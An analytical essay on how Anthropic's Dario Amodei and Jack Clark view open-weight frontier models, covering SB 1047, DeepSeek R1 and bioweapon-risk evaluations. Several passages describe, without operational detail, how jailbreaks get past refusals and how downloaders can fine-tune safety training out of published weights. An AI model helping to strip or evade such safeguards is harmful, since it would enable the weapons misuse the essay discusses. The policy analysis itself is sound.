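# Anthropic leaders' views on open-weight frontier models and proliferation risk

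## What open weights are and why Anthropic's leaders consider them riskier

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. Two of its co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have both spoken publicly about what happens when a developer publishes a powerful AI model for anyone to download. Amodei broadly thinks that publication is useful for most models but risky for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Clark has said that proliferation is guaranteed, meaning that such capabilities will spread to people whom the first developers cannot supervise.

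Anthropic has a financial interest in this debate because it sells access to Claude and does not let customers download it. In July 2025 Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that most of the company's sales came from other businesses whose software sends requests to Claude, and that revenue had grown from $1 billion to perhaps $4.5 billion in half a year, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). A good model that anyone can download competes directly with this business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, so they share this interest. Critics see Anthropic's warnings as a way to protect its business. Amodei rejects the charge, and wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models. The company's financial interest is weak evidence about whether its argument is sound, but it is a reason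 to want outside checks on Anthropic's measurements.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through its own service. "Open source" strictly means more than open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Many people, including Amodei, call these models "open source" anyway.

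Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of their value to a rival that collects enough of the model's outputs.

### What publication takes away

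When someone asks a closed model for help making a pathogen, the request goes to the developer's servers. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the user finds a way around the refusal (a "jailbreak"), a separate program called a classifier can read the answer and block it. The developer can also notice a pattern of such requests and ban the account. If the same jailbreak starts working for many people, the developer can patch the model or, in the worst case, withdraw it.

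With published weights, the same person can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't see requests or ban an account. No classifier runs unless the user installs one. The trained refusals do come with the download, but Özcan and colleagues write that people can fine-tune them away with minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident without standard tests detecting it. If the developer releases a patched model, users can keep running the old one. Licence terms don't make up for these missing controls either. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

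A developer also cannot recall weights after releasing them, which matters because tests for dangerous capabilities are imperfect. Amodei told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-108*) that developers would probably, at least once, judge a model safe and then discover that it was not, and that they would need some way to recall it. A developer that keeps its weights closed can do this. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Fudan University, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been downloaded to thousands of hard drives.

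Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a July 2026 open letter in which technology companies wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail". Amodei concedes much of this. He accepts that people can jailbreak any model, and a thief who steals the weights gets everything a download would have provided. So the argument is only that closed models are less risky than open ones, and it assumes that the closed developer uses the controls available to it. A developer that runs no classifiers and does not monitor use offers little more protection than a download does.

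Amodei is mainly concerned about biological and cyber attacks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explains why biology worries him most. Releasing a plague usually takes advanced training, and people with that training tend to have careers to lose and seldom want to do it. A model that coached a novice through weeks or months of laboratory work would give that ability to people who want to use it but usually lack the skill. Pathogens also spread by themselves, while vaccines and treatment take organisation and time. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them for state espionage, but they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Amodei allows that few violent people may have the patience for a months-long biological project, and he thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible. He worries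 about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

Very little of this applies to a weak model. If a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine gives, there is nothing for a filter or a recall to protect, and publishing it is close to purely beneficial. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, among the ten open-weight text models downloaded most from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, some were about 400 times the size of others. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a gap that large makes a single rule for all open models hard to defend.

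### The warning to the Senate

Amodei drew the same distinction at a hearing on 25 July 2023, although the best-known phrase from his testimony is usually quoted without it. Near the end, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, mentioned a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that people had built to make nonconsensual sexual images, and Meta's language model LLaMA, which had leaked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and by his own account a lifelong advocate of open source, answered first. He repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: if nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open-source bombs?

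Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but he qualified it. He said that open source speeds up most sciences, and that within AI there was room for small and medium open models, whose benefits may outweigh their drawbacks. He called the risks of the open models released by then "relatively limited" and said, "construed very narrowly, I'm not sure I have an objection." But he expected frontier models to pose biological risks within two to three years, and he said of "the scaling of open source models": "I think it's going down a very ..."

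He then listed the kinds of control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights, which were much the same as those described above. He said there might be ways to release a model that make its guardrails harder to remove, but he called this "a much harder problem" and wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve it. He also thought "open source" was a misnomer because it suggests small developers who improve things quickly, whereas he was talking about companies that spend tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars training one model.

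The testimony circulated widely again in June 2026, and Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of using safety as a "moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. Amodei had told the senators to plan for biological risks in 2025 or 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. By those figures, his forecast was about right. But the figures are Anthropic's, and the models whose release he ties to them were its own closed models. Özcan and colleagues, writing in July 2025, had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, though they warn against taking that as proof of safety.

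### Openness as a "red herring"

Two years after the hearing, in the interview for the *Big Technology Podcast*, Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether customers would drop Claude when open models became good enough. Amodei called open source "a red herring" and said he did not think it mattered that the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was open. He was talking about competition, and said he only asks whether a rival model is better at the tasks that matter, so his remarks contradict what he said at the hearing much less than they appear to. His reasons are still worth testing because they bear on what open weights are good for.

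Amodei began with the difference between weights and source code. A programmer can read source code, see what it does and fix it; "here we can't see inside the model." That is true, but most people download weights to fine-tune the model, run it on private data, or keep one exact version for as long as they need it. Amodei replied that cloud services increasingly offer fine-tuning, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers study a model's internal activity. That would cover a lot of research and business use, but customers would still depend on the provider. The security researcher Niels Provos stressed the advantage of independence in June 2026. As Noqta summarises his essay, open weights run inside the user's own systems and no political order can revoke them. Provos had a recent example of why openness matters to customers apart from a model's quality. When Anthropic pulled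 Fable 5, businesses turned to open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Amodei also argued that contributions do not add up as they do in software, where thousands of people can improve one shared program. He seems mostly right. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Özcan and colleagues cite both figures as signs of how far open models have spread, but many separate variants are different from a single model that keeps improving because many people work on it. They also admit that few studies have examined what open-weight models contribute to the economy.

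Kantrowitz then objected that an open model is free and cheap to run. Amodei replied, "It's not free," and said that someone has to supply the computers and make the model fast. Even so, the customer saves whatever the developer would have charged on top of that and can choose among hosts. A year later, in the July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it.

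In the interview, Amodei said that openness makes no difference because large models have to run in the cloud anyway. This partly conflicts with the safety argument. If it were strictly true, cloud companies could watch for misuse and cut people off, so publishing the weights would give away much less control. The safety argument depends on an attacker being able to rent or buy ordinary servers, load the weights and work unobserved. That seems more realistic for a group with some money, though a lone amateur would have more trouble with the largest models.

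### Defences that need the weights

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains Amodei's fullest list of defences against biological misuse, some of which work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

| Defence | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Poorly. A downloader can fine-tune them away. |
| Classifiers that block dangerous answers | No. A downloader can leave them out. |
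| Transparency rules for developers | Partly. They reveal test results but give no control over copies. |
| Laws aimed at bioweapon risk | It depends. A duty to test before release does; a duty to run classifiers does not. |
| Screening of orders for synthetic genes | Yes. The supplier checks the order, whichever model the customer used. |
| Treaties | Yes in principle, if governments agree and comply. |
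| Early detection, cleaner air, vaccines, protective equipment | Yes. They act on the pathogen. |

Amodei relies least on the defences in the lower half of the table. He supports compulsory gene screening, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, but he calls screening "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute." He has limited hopes for vaccines and the rest because attack is so much faster than defence in biology. For now, he writes, "preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense." Anthropic's classifiers, which are one such safeguard, account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users on some models.

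The essay's argument has a gap here because it does not discuss open models. If the main defence is a set of safeguards that anyone who downloads a model can remove, it protects the public only until an open model becomes equally capable. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Counting from mid-2025, when Anthropic saw signs that its models could give real help with weapons work, open models would reach that level between late 2025 and spring 2027. This estimate is crude because the lag on general tasks may not apply to pathogens, but it suggests that safeguards on Claude provide a delay of months or a couple of years.

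Even if closed models stay far ahead of open ones, it is hard to see how their owners could neutralise whatever people attempt with open models without watching what people run on their own computers all over the world. Amodei warns in the same essay against AI surveillance by democracies as well as by autocracies. He also thinks a stronger defender helps least in biology.

Amodei's later proposals come closer to filling this gap. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and wanted the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed". An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the tests would have to identify an unsafe model before its weights are published.

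## The SB 1047 letters of 2024: who answers for what others do with a model

In 2024, two years before Amodei's essay, California came close to requiring developers to test AI models before release. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to developers who trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required them to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable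 risk of such harm and let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke these rules.

SB 1047 applied the same duties to developers whether they published their weights or kept them. Critics doubted that open developers could meet those duties as easily as closed developers. Anthropic sent California two letters about the bill. Neither discusses open-weight release, so readers have to infer the implications for it from what the company wrote about liability and fine-tuning.

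### The open-source objections

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, invests in open-source AI developers. On 2 August it wrote to Wiener that the bill favoured closed models. It read the bill as covering anyone who modified a large model in any way, including startups that build on open models because they are cheaper. It also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The firm read this as covering copies outside the developer's control, and nobody who has published weights could comply with that.

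The claim about modifiers was overstated. The bill's main duties fell on "developers", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed the June version, explained that this meant people who trained a very large model or fine-tuned one with a great deal of computing power. a16z's objection to the shutdown rule had more merit. The committee assured open-source users that developers only had to shut down models they controlled, but the June definition applied that limit only to derivatives, not to "a covered model" itself. Legislators extended the limit to covered models in August.

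Other critics worried about indirect effects. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, warned of "undue burdens" on open-source development that would limit startups' access to advanced models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, told KQED that making open models harder to release would make it harder for researchers to study cutting-edge AI and spot problems. Reading the bill more carefully doesn't resolve this concern, because a startup with no duties under SB 1047 is still worse off if Meta decides that publishing its next large model is too great a legal risk. That decision would depend heavily on what Meta could be liable for, which was the main subject of Anthropic's first letter.

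### The July letter

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the company's letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic labelled the letter "support if amended" and wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood.

Anthropic mainly objected that the state could penalise a developer for an inadequate safety and security protocol (SSP) before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might well require the wrong ones. Anthropic's own policy had taken months to draft, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. It proposed that developers should write whatever SSP they liked, publish it and be honest about whether they followed it. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a developer had no SSP,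 failed to implement it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.

After a catastrophe, a court would look at the quality of the SSP. If the SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor" (someone who uses or alters the model after its release).

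Anthropic defended this rule by contrasting AI developers with laptop makers. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour and to resist attempts to use it destructively. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

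This is convincing for a closed model but harder to apply to published weights, because a downloader can fine-tune the refusals away. Before release, the publisher could have removed the refusals itself, tested what the model would do without them, and kept the weights private if the results were alarming. After release, it is arguably in the laptop maker's position, with no power over what strangers do. On that view, a court would mainly examine the decision to publish. Anthropic's argument seems to imply this, since it rests on what a developer could have foreseen and prevented, but the company did not say so explicitly.

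The June version of the bill let the attorney general seek a court order to delete a model's weights. Anthropic also objected to this in its letter, saying that deletion could destroy an asset that took enormous time and resources to create. It proposed "full securing" instead, which would require the developer to delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those under high security. Either order would take a closed model out of use. If the weights had been published, though, either order would affect only the developer's own copies, and everyone else could keep running theirs. Anthropic probably wrote this clause with developers like itself in mind.

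### A $5 million change to a $200 million model

When someone other than the developer alters a model, the law needs a rule for deciding whose model it now is. Anthropic proposed that a fine-tuned version should count as a new model once the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the bill's duties on larger, better-resourced companies.

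Suppose a company trains a model for $200 million and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $5 million on fine-tuning that removes the refusals. The threshold for a new model is ten percent of the original training cost, or $20 million, so the stranger's version does not count as one. The original company remains the only developer with duties under the bill. Most real cases would fall even further below the threshold, since removing refusals usually costs far less than $5 million.

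If a group used the altered model to make a pathogen that killed many people, the developer would not be liable under Anthropic's proposal merely because the group had used its model. A court would have to find that the developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) fell short of best practice and that this contributed to the deaths. The developer would have a weak defence if it had tested only the version that refuses harmful requests and had no plan for fine-tuning by outsiders. If it had also tested the model with refusals removed and found that it gave no more help than a textbook, its defence would be good.

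The final bill required a developer's safety and security protocol to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If a developer had broken its duty of reasonable care, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost for a first violation, which would be $20 million on $200 million of computing. Damages after a mass-casualty attack could be far larger.

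A closed developer faces the same standard but has more chances to meet it, because a court can also count the precautions it took after release. A developer that publishes its weights has to take nearly all of its precautions beforehand. Under the final bill, it also mattered whether a developer's SSP was worse than those of other developers with comparably powerful models. If most of them monitor their users, a developer that publishes its weights starts at a disadvantage, although a court might accept that different kinds of release need different plans. The person who misused the model, meanwhile, may be impossible to find or unable to pay damages.

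Legislators did not adopt Anthropic's 10% formula, which would have left publishers of expensive models responsible for more of other people's changes than the final bill did. In the final bill, a fine-tuned version became a new model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who spent $15 million fine-tuning a $1 billion model, and used enough computing power, would therefore have become the developer of the new version. Under Anthropic's formula, the threshold for that model would have been $100 million, so the original company would have remained responsible.

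The final wording also treated cheap fine-tuning oddly. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the work cost more than $10 million but used no more than the threshold number of operations. Read literally, the $5 million version was neither a new model nor a derivative. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the August version, the blogger thezvi took the original developer to be responsible for fine-tunes below $10 million, which is probably what legislators intended. On the literal reading, the company might still have been responsible, because the bill also covered harm that the original model materially enabled.

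### Free to publish, at a price

Anthropic could reply to the open-source critics that developers are still free to publish their models if they are held liable after harm occurs. Under its July proposal, no official would approve a release or dictate the contents of a developer's safety and security protocol. Companies that did not believe in catastrophic risks could ignore those risks, "though they do so at their own peril".

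thezvi went further and argued that a developer who cannot release a model with reasonable care should not release it. If the rule hampered open models more, that would be because they were more dangerous. Courts could already hold negligent companies liable under existing law. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that last point, because contracts between software makers and users bar many negligence claims. But the rule it cited concerns purely economic losses, and the victims of a pathogen would have suffered much more than that and would usually have no contract with the developer.

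A company would still have been free to publish a model's weights, but it would have carried the legal risk while most of the benefit went to the people who downloaded them. The best argument for the AI Alliance's worry is that a cautious company might therefore keep weights private even when publishing them would do more good than harm. Liability can also deter too little, since a pandemic could do more damage than any company could pay for.

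This defence also fits Anthropic's proposal better than it fits the bill California's legislature passed. That bill banned releasing a model when doing so posed an unreasonable risk, and it let the attorney general seek a court order (an injunction) before any harm had occurred.

### What the legislature adopted

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments in August and rejected others. He said the changes also addressed concerns from the open-source community, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The most useful change for people who fine-tune open models was probably the $10 million minimum.

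| Subject | Bill in June 2024 | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a fine-tuned version becomes a new model | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Penalties on developers before harm | Broadly available | Only for failures or false statements about the SSP, or imminent catastrophe | Mainly for imminent threats; injunctions available more widely |
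| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes | No | No, but another state agency took over some powers |
| Deletion of weights | A named remedy | "Full securing" instead | Neither is named |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on Anthropic's behalf on 21 August 2024, describing the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He said that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He welcomed the rule that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream harm, with their liability tied to the quality of their safety and security protocols (SSPs). His remaining worries included injunctions issued before any harm had occurred and ambiguous rules for compulsory audits. He thought the bill's burden was probably manageable.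 He also thought serious misuse might begin within one to three years, before Congress was likely to act.

The bill passed its final Senate vote 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether developers deployed a system in high-risk settings. He did not mention open source, so the veto did not settle the critics' argument about it. A law that followed his reasoning and covered dangerous small models could have reached many more open developers.

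California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had traded away liability provisions. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to meet any particular standard. This was close to the transparency half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, without the liability that was supposed to make the plans effective. Anthropic supported SB 53, then began advocating mandatory testing in 2026.

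### Amodei's later accounts

In an August 2026 reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei defended Anthropic's record. He wrote that the company had been "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and pointed out that both California bills exempted smaller companies. The cutoff was $500 million for SB 53 and lower for SB 1047, "but we objected to that," he wrote.

"Ambivalent" is a fair description of Anthropic, which withheld support in July and leaned in favour in August. But Anthropic did not object to the $100 million threshold in either letter, though it may have done so in private. In July it asked for a state agency to have the power to raise the threshold later, while keeping $100 million as the starting point. It also called its own safety policy a reasonable burden for companies that could afford to train such a model. In August Amodei noted the debate over thresholds and wrote that the bill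 largely exempted smaller players. SB 53's cutoff is based on annual revenue, while SB 1047's was based on the cost of training one model, so a startup with rich investors and few customers could fall above SB 1047's cutoff and below SB 53's.

Amodei gave a longer account in December 2026, in reply to a critic who wanted stronger regulation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated it in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalled working on the bill for hours a day over several weeks and writing most of the July letter himself. He had believed the original bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, so Anthropic sought a compromise and tried to soften the industry's opposition. After the August letter, which he now described as cautious support, he called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

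This sounds more committed than "ambivalent". The difference may come from the audience, since Baker was worried about too much regulation and the December critic about too little. Amodei does not mention an objection to the threshold in his longer account.

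## DeepSeek's release in January 2025: Amodei on chips, Clark on proliferation

About four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a more ordinary language model it had released a few weeks earlier. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on a range of tasks. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, which many people compared with the billions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%.

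Some people doubted DeepSeek's account. Fortune (2025) reported that US authorities were checking whether DeepSeek had got around the American chip ban by buying through Singapore, and that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group tied to DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Amodei took DeepSeek at its word but still argued that people had misread the release.

Amodei and Clark published their responses within days of each other. Amodei wrote about chips and the power of states, and Clark about how easily others could now copy what R1 did.

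### Why Amodei expected a cheap model

Amodei described three dynamics of AI development in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The first is scaling, in which models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

The second is that researchers keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. He stressed that companies put the savings into training better models, which are worth so much that total spending stays the same or rises.

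The third is that developers occasionally find something new to scale. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning, used here to reward a model's chains of thought when they reach correct answers to practice problems. Companies had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

Amodei then estimated what V3 should have cost. If costs fall 4x in a year, a company can match a year-old American model for a quarter of the price. Amodei put V3 about 2x lower on the scaling curve than the American models, so it was about as good as they would have been on half the budget. Combining the two factors, a model eight times cheaper than its American predecessors would have been normal.

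He said Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not give exact costs for those predecessors. The table uses an assumed cost of $30 million and shows how much the result depends on his guesses.

| Assumed fall in costs | Normal saving for a model like V3 | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year, over a full year (Amodei's sum) | 8x | $3.8 million |
| 4x a year, over 7 to 10 months | 4.5x to 6.3x | $4.7 to $6.7 million |
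| 1.68x a year, over a full year | 3.4x | $8.9 million |

The middle row uses Amodei's own estimate of how much older the comparable American models were. The last row uses a rate his team published in 2020, which left out hardware improvements and which he thought was out of date. DeepSeek's $6 million is a little worse than the trend in the first row, on trend in the second and better in the third. His conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" therefore depends on a rate close to the 4x guess. But even on the slowest assumption, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by a factor of about 1.5, which is far short of doing for $6 million what had cost others billions.

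Comparing the $6 million with billions was misleading in any case, because the $6 million covered one training run and the billions covered whole companies. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach the expected point on the cost curve.

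Amodei was less impressed by R1. He said reinforcement learning was at a "crossover point", so cheap that any company with a strong base model could add it. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more on that stage of training.

### One AI power or two

Most of the essay's policy argument concerns what comes after R1. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build. Several American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, the world would have two AI powers, and he feared that China could pull ahead, even from an equal position, by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China did not, the US and its allies would have such systems to themselves, at least for a time, and might make their lead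 last because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei argued that China could not make enough good chips of its own in time, so only "well-enforced export controls" could keep it from getting millions. He said DeepSeek's 50,000 chips did not show that the controls had failed. Some were probably smuggled, some had probably reached China before a 2023 rule banned them, and some were H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal and that he wanted banned. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

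404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's case as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. That summary is harsh but roughly accurate, and his essay offers little to a reader who distrusts both. Amodei gave a better reason in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. Opponents of AI safety laws say that if America slows down, China will jump ahead, and he called this "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, American companies could spend perhaps six months making their systems safe, but without a lead they could not. So he saw export controls partly as a way to give American companies time for safety work.

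Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had kept R1 on its own servers, so the essay was not a case against open weights. He called the release of weights "mostly" a red herring months before he said so to Kantrowitz. He also doubted that open models would help people resist a dictatorship, since a citizen with model weights on a flash drive would still face a state with far more computing power.

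But he made an exception for very powerful models, which he did not want China to get by theft or by release. He also suggested that America could share AI's benefits with China by renting it access to models for drug research or energy while blocking weapons work, an arrangement that requires the weights to stay closed.

### Clark's 800,000 samples

Clark covered R1 in issue 397 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under a headline claiming that "AI proliferation is guaranteed". He thought most people had missed the important part of DeepSeek's paper, which was a recipe for turning other models into reasoning models.

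DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on a small number of long chains of thought, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with clear solutions, such as maths and coding. It used the improved model to help build a set of about 800,000 worked examples. Then it fine-tuned other companies' open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on those examples, without reinforcement learning. The larger of the resulting models came close to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on a competitive programming test and beat it on a mathematics test.

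Clark concluded that a government that wants to limit who has reasoning models can restrict chips and electricity, but it also has to stop the models' chains of thought from leaking, because a rival can train on them. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which made copying harder. Once R1 was available for download, anyone could generate as many chains of thought as they liked, and Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot." DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method, so people could make their own examples from scratch. He called the result a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide.

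Clark did not sound alarmed. He ended with "Kudos to DeepSeek for being so bold", which is odd praise under a headline about guaranteed proliferation, especially from a founder of a company that sells closed models.

"Moot" is too strong if it means that chips no longer matter. Training on the examples gives a model roughly the skill of the model that wrote them, and the copies came close to o1-mini but not to o1, so a company that wants to go beyond R1 still has to do its own expensive training. Amodei and Clark can both be right, because Amodei was asking who would reach the frontier first and Clark's point concerns what everyone else can do soon afterwards. Clark's point matters more for the danger that worries Amodei most, a novice making a pathogen, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough.

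### How dangerous was R1?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He also said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously and said he hoped its engineers would come and work in America.

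At a forum at the end of April 2025, Clark played the threat down further, calling the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown", according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*. He said its model was six to eight months behind the American frontier, mainly because the company lacked computing power, and that it was not yet a concern for the Pentagon.

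In June, Clark told a House committee on competition with China how AI models had responded to 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons, all of which experts had rated as concerning (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. So DeepSeek's model had some blocks by then, and Claude still answered about half the questions.

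On a set of tasks testing how much the models could help with designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and the update about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. However, R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions from one test about weaponisation, and all of them beat human experts. Clark did not explain this exception. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that September, Clark (2025) concluded that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

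An open-weight model's capability scores matter far more than its refusals, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Better refusals would have protected the public mainly from people using DeepSeek's own app. Anthropic's results therefore suggest that publishing R1's weights did little harm, and that publishing Claude Sonnet 4's weights would have been much riskier. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Clark wants such tests kept private so that developers can't train for them.

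In the June testimony Clark called AI "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem." His first recommendation was tightening limits on chip sales to China to control proliferation, though five months earlier he had written that limiting chips was not enough. He also asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" but did not say which. Since a published model is available in every country, such a rule would in practice stop American companies from publishing the models it covered, but it could not restrict DeepSeek's R1.

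A committee member later asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licences for open models. Clark answered that the government should be able to test frontier models, "foreign or domestic, open or proprietary", but did not address licences.

### Do the controls make China more efficient?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of limited computing power and have given Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly attributes China's pursuit of other kinds of progress to such constraints. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes efficient open-weight models gaining users while Chinese chips begin to run popular models, and raises the possibility of a China-centred AI ecosystem. The state newspaper Global Times agrees. Tao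 (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips.

Amodei replied in the essay that scarcity did not explain V3. He wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies and that its engineers were simply very talented. He also argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable. If a new method gets twice as much out of every chip, both countries can train better models than before, but the country with more chips still trains the better one.

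The second reply is the stronger one. The first is hard to reconcile with what Clark told Congress that September, when he argued that the controls were working because DeepSeek had a fourfold disadvantage in computing power and had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips. Perhaps the gap had widened by then, as Amodei had predicted. But a company that short of computing power has a strong reason to use it efficiently, so the critics are probably right about the incentive.

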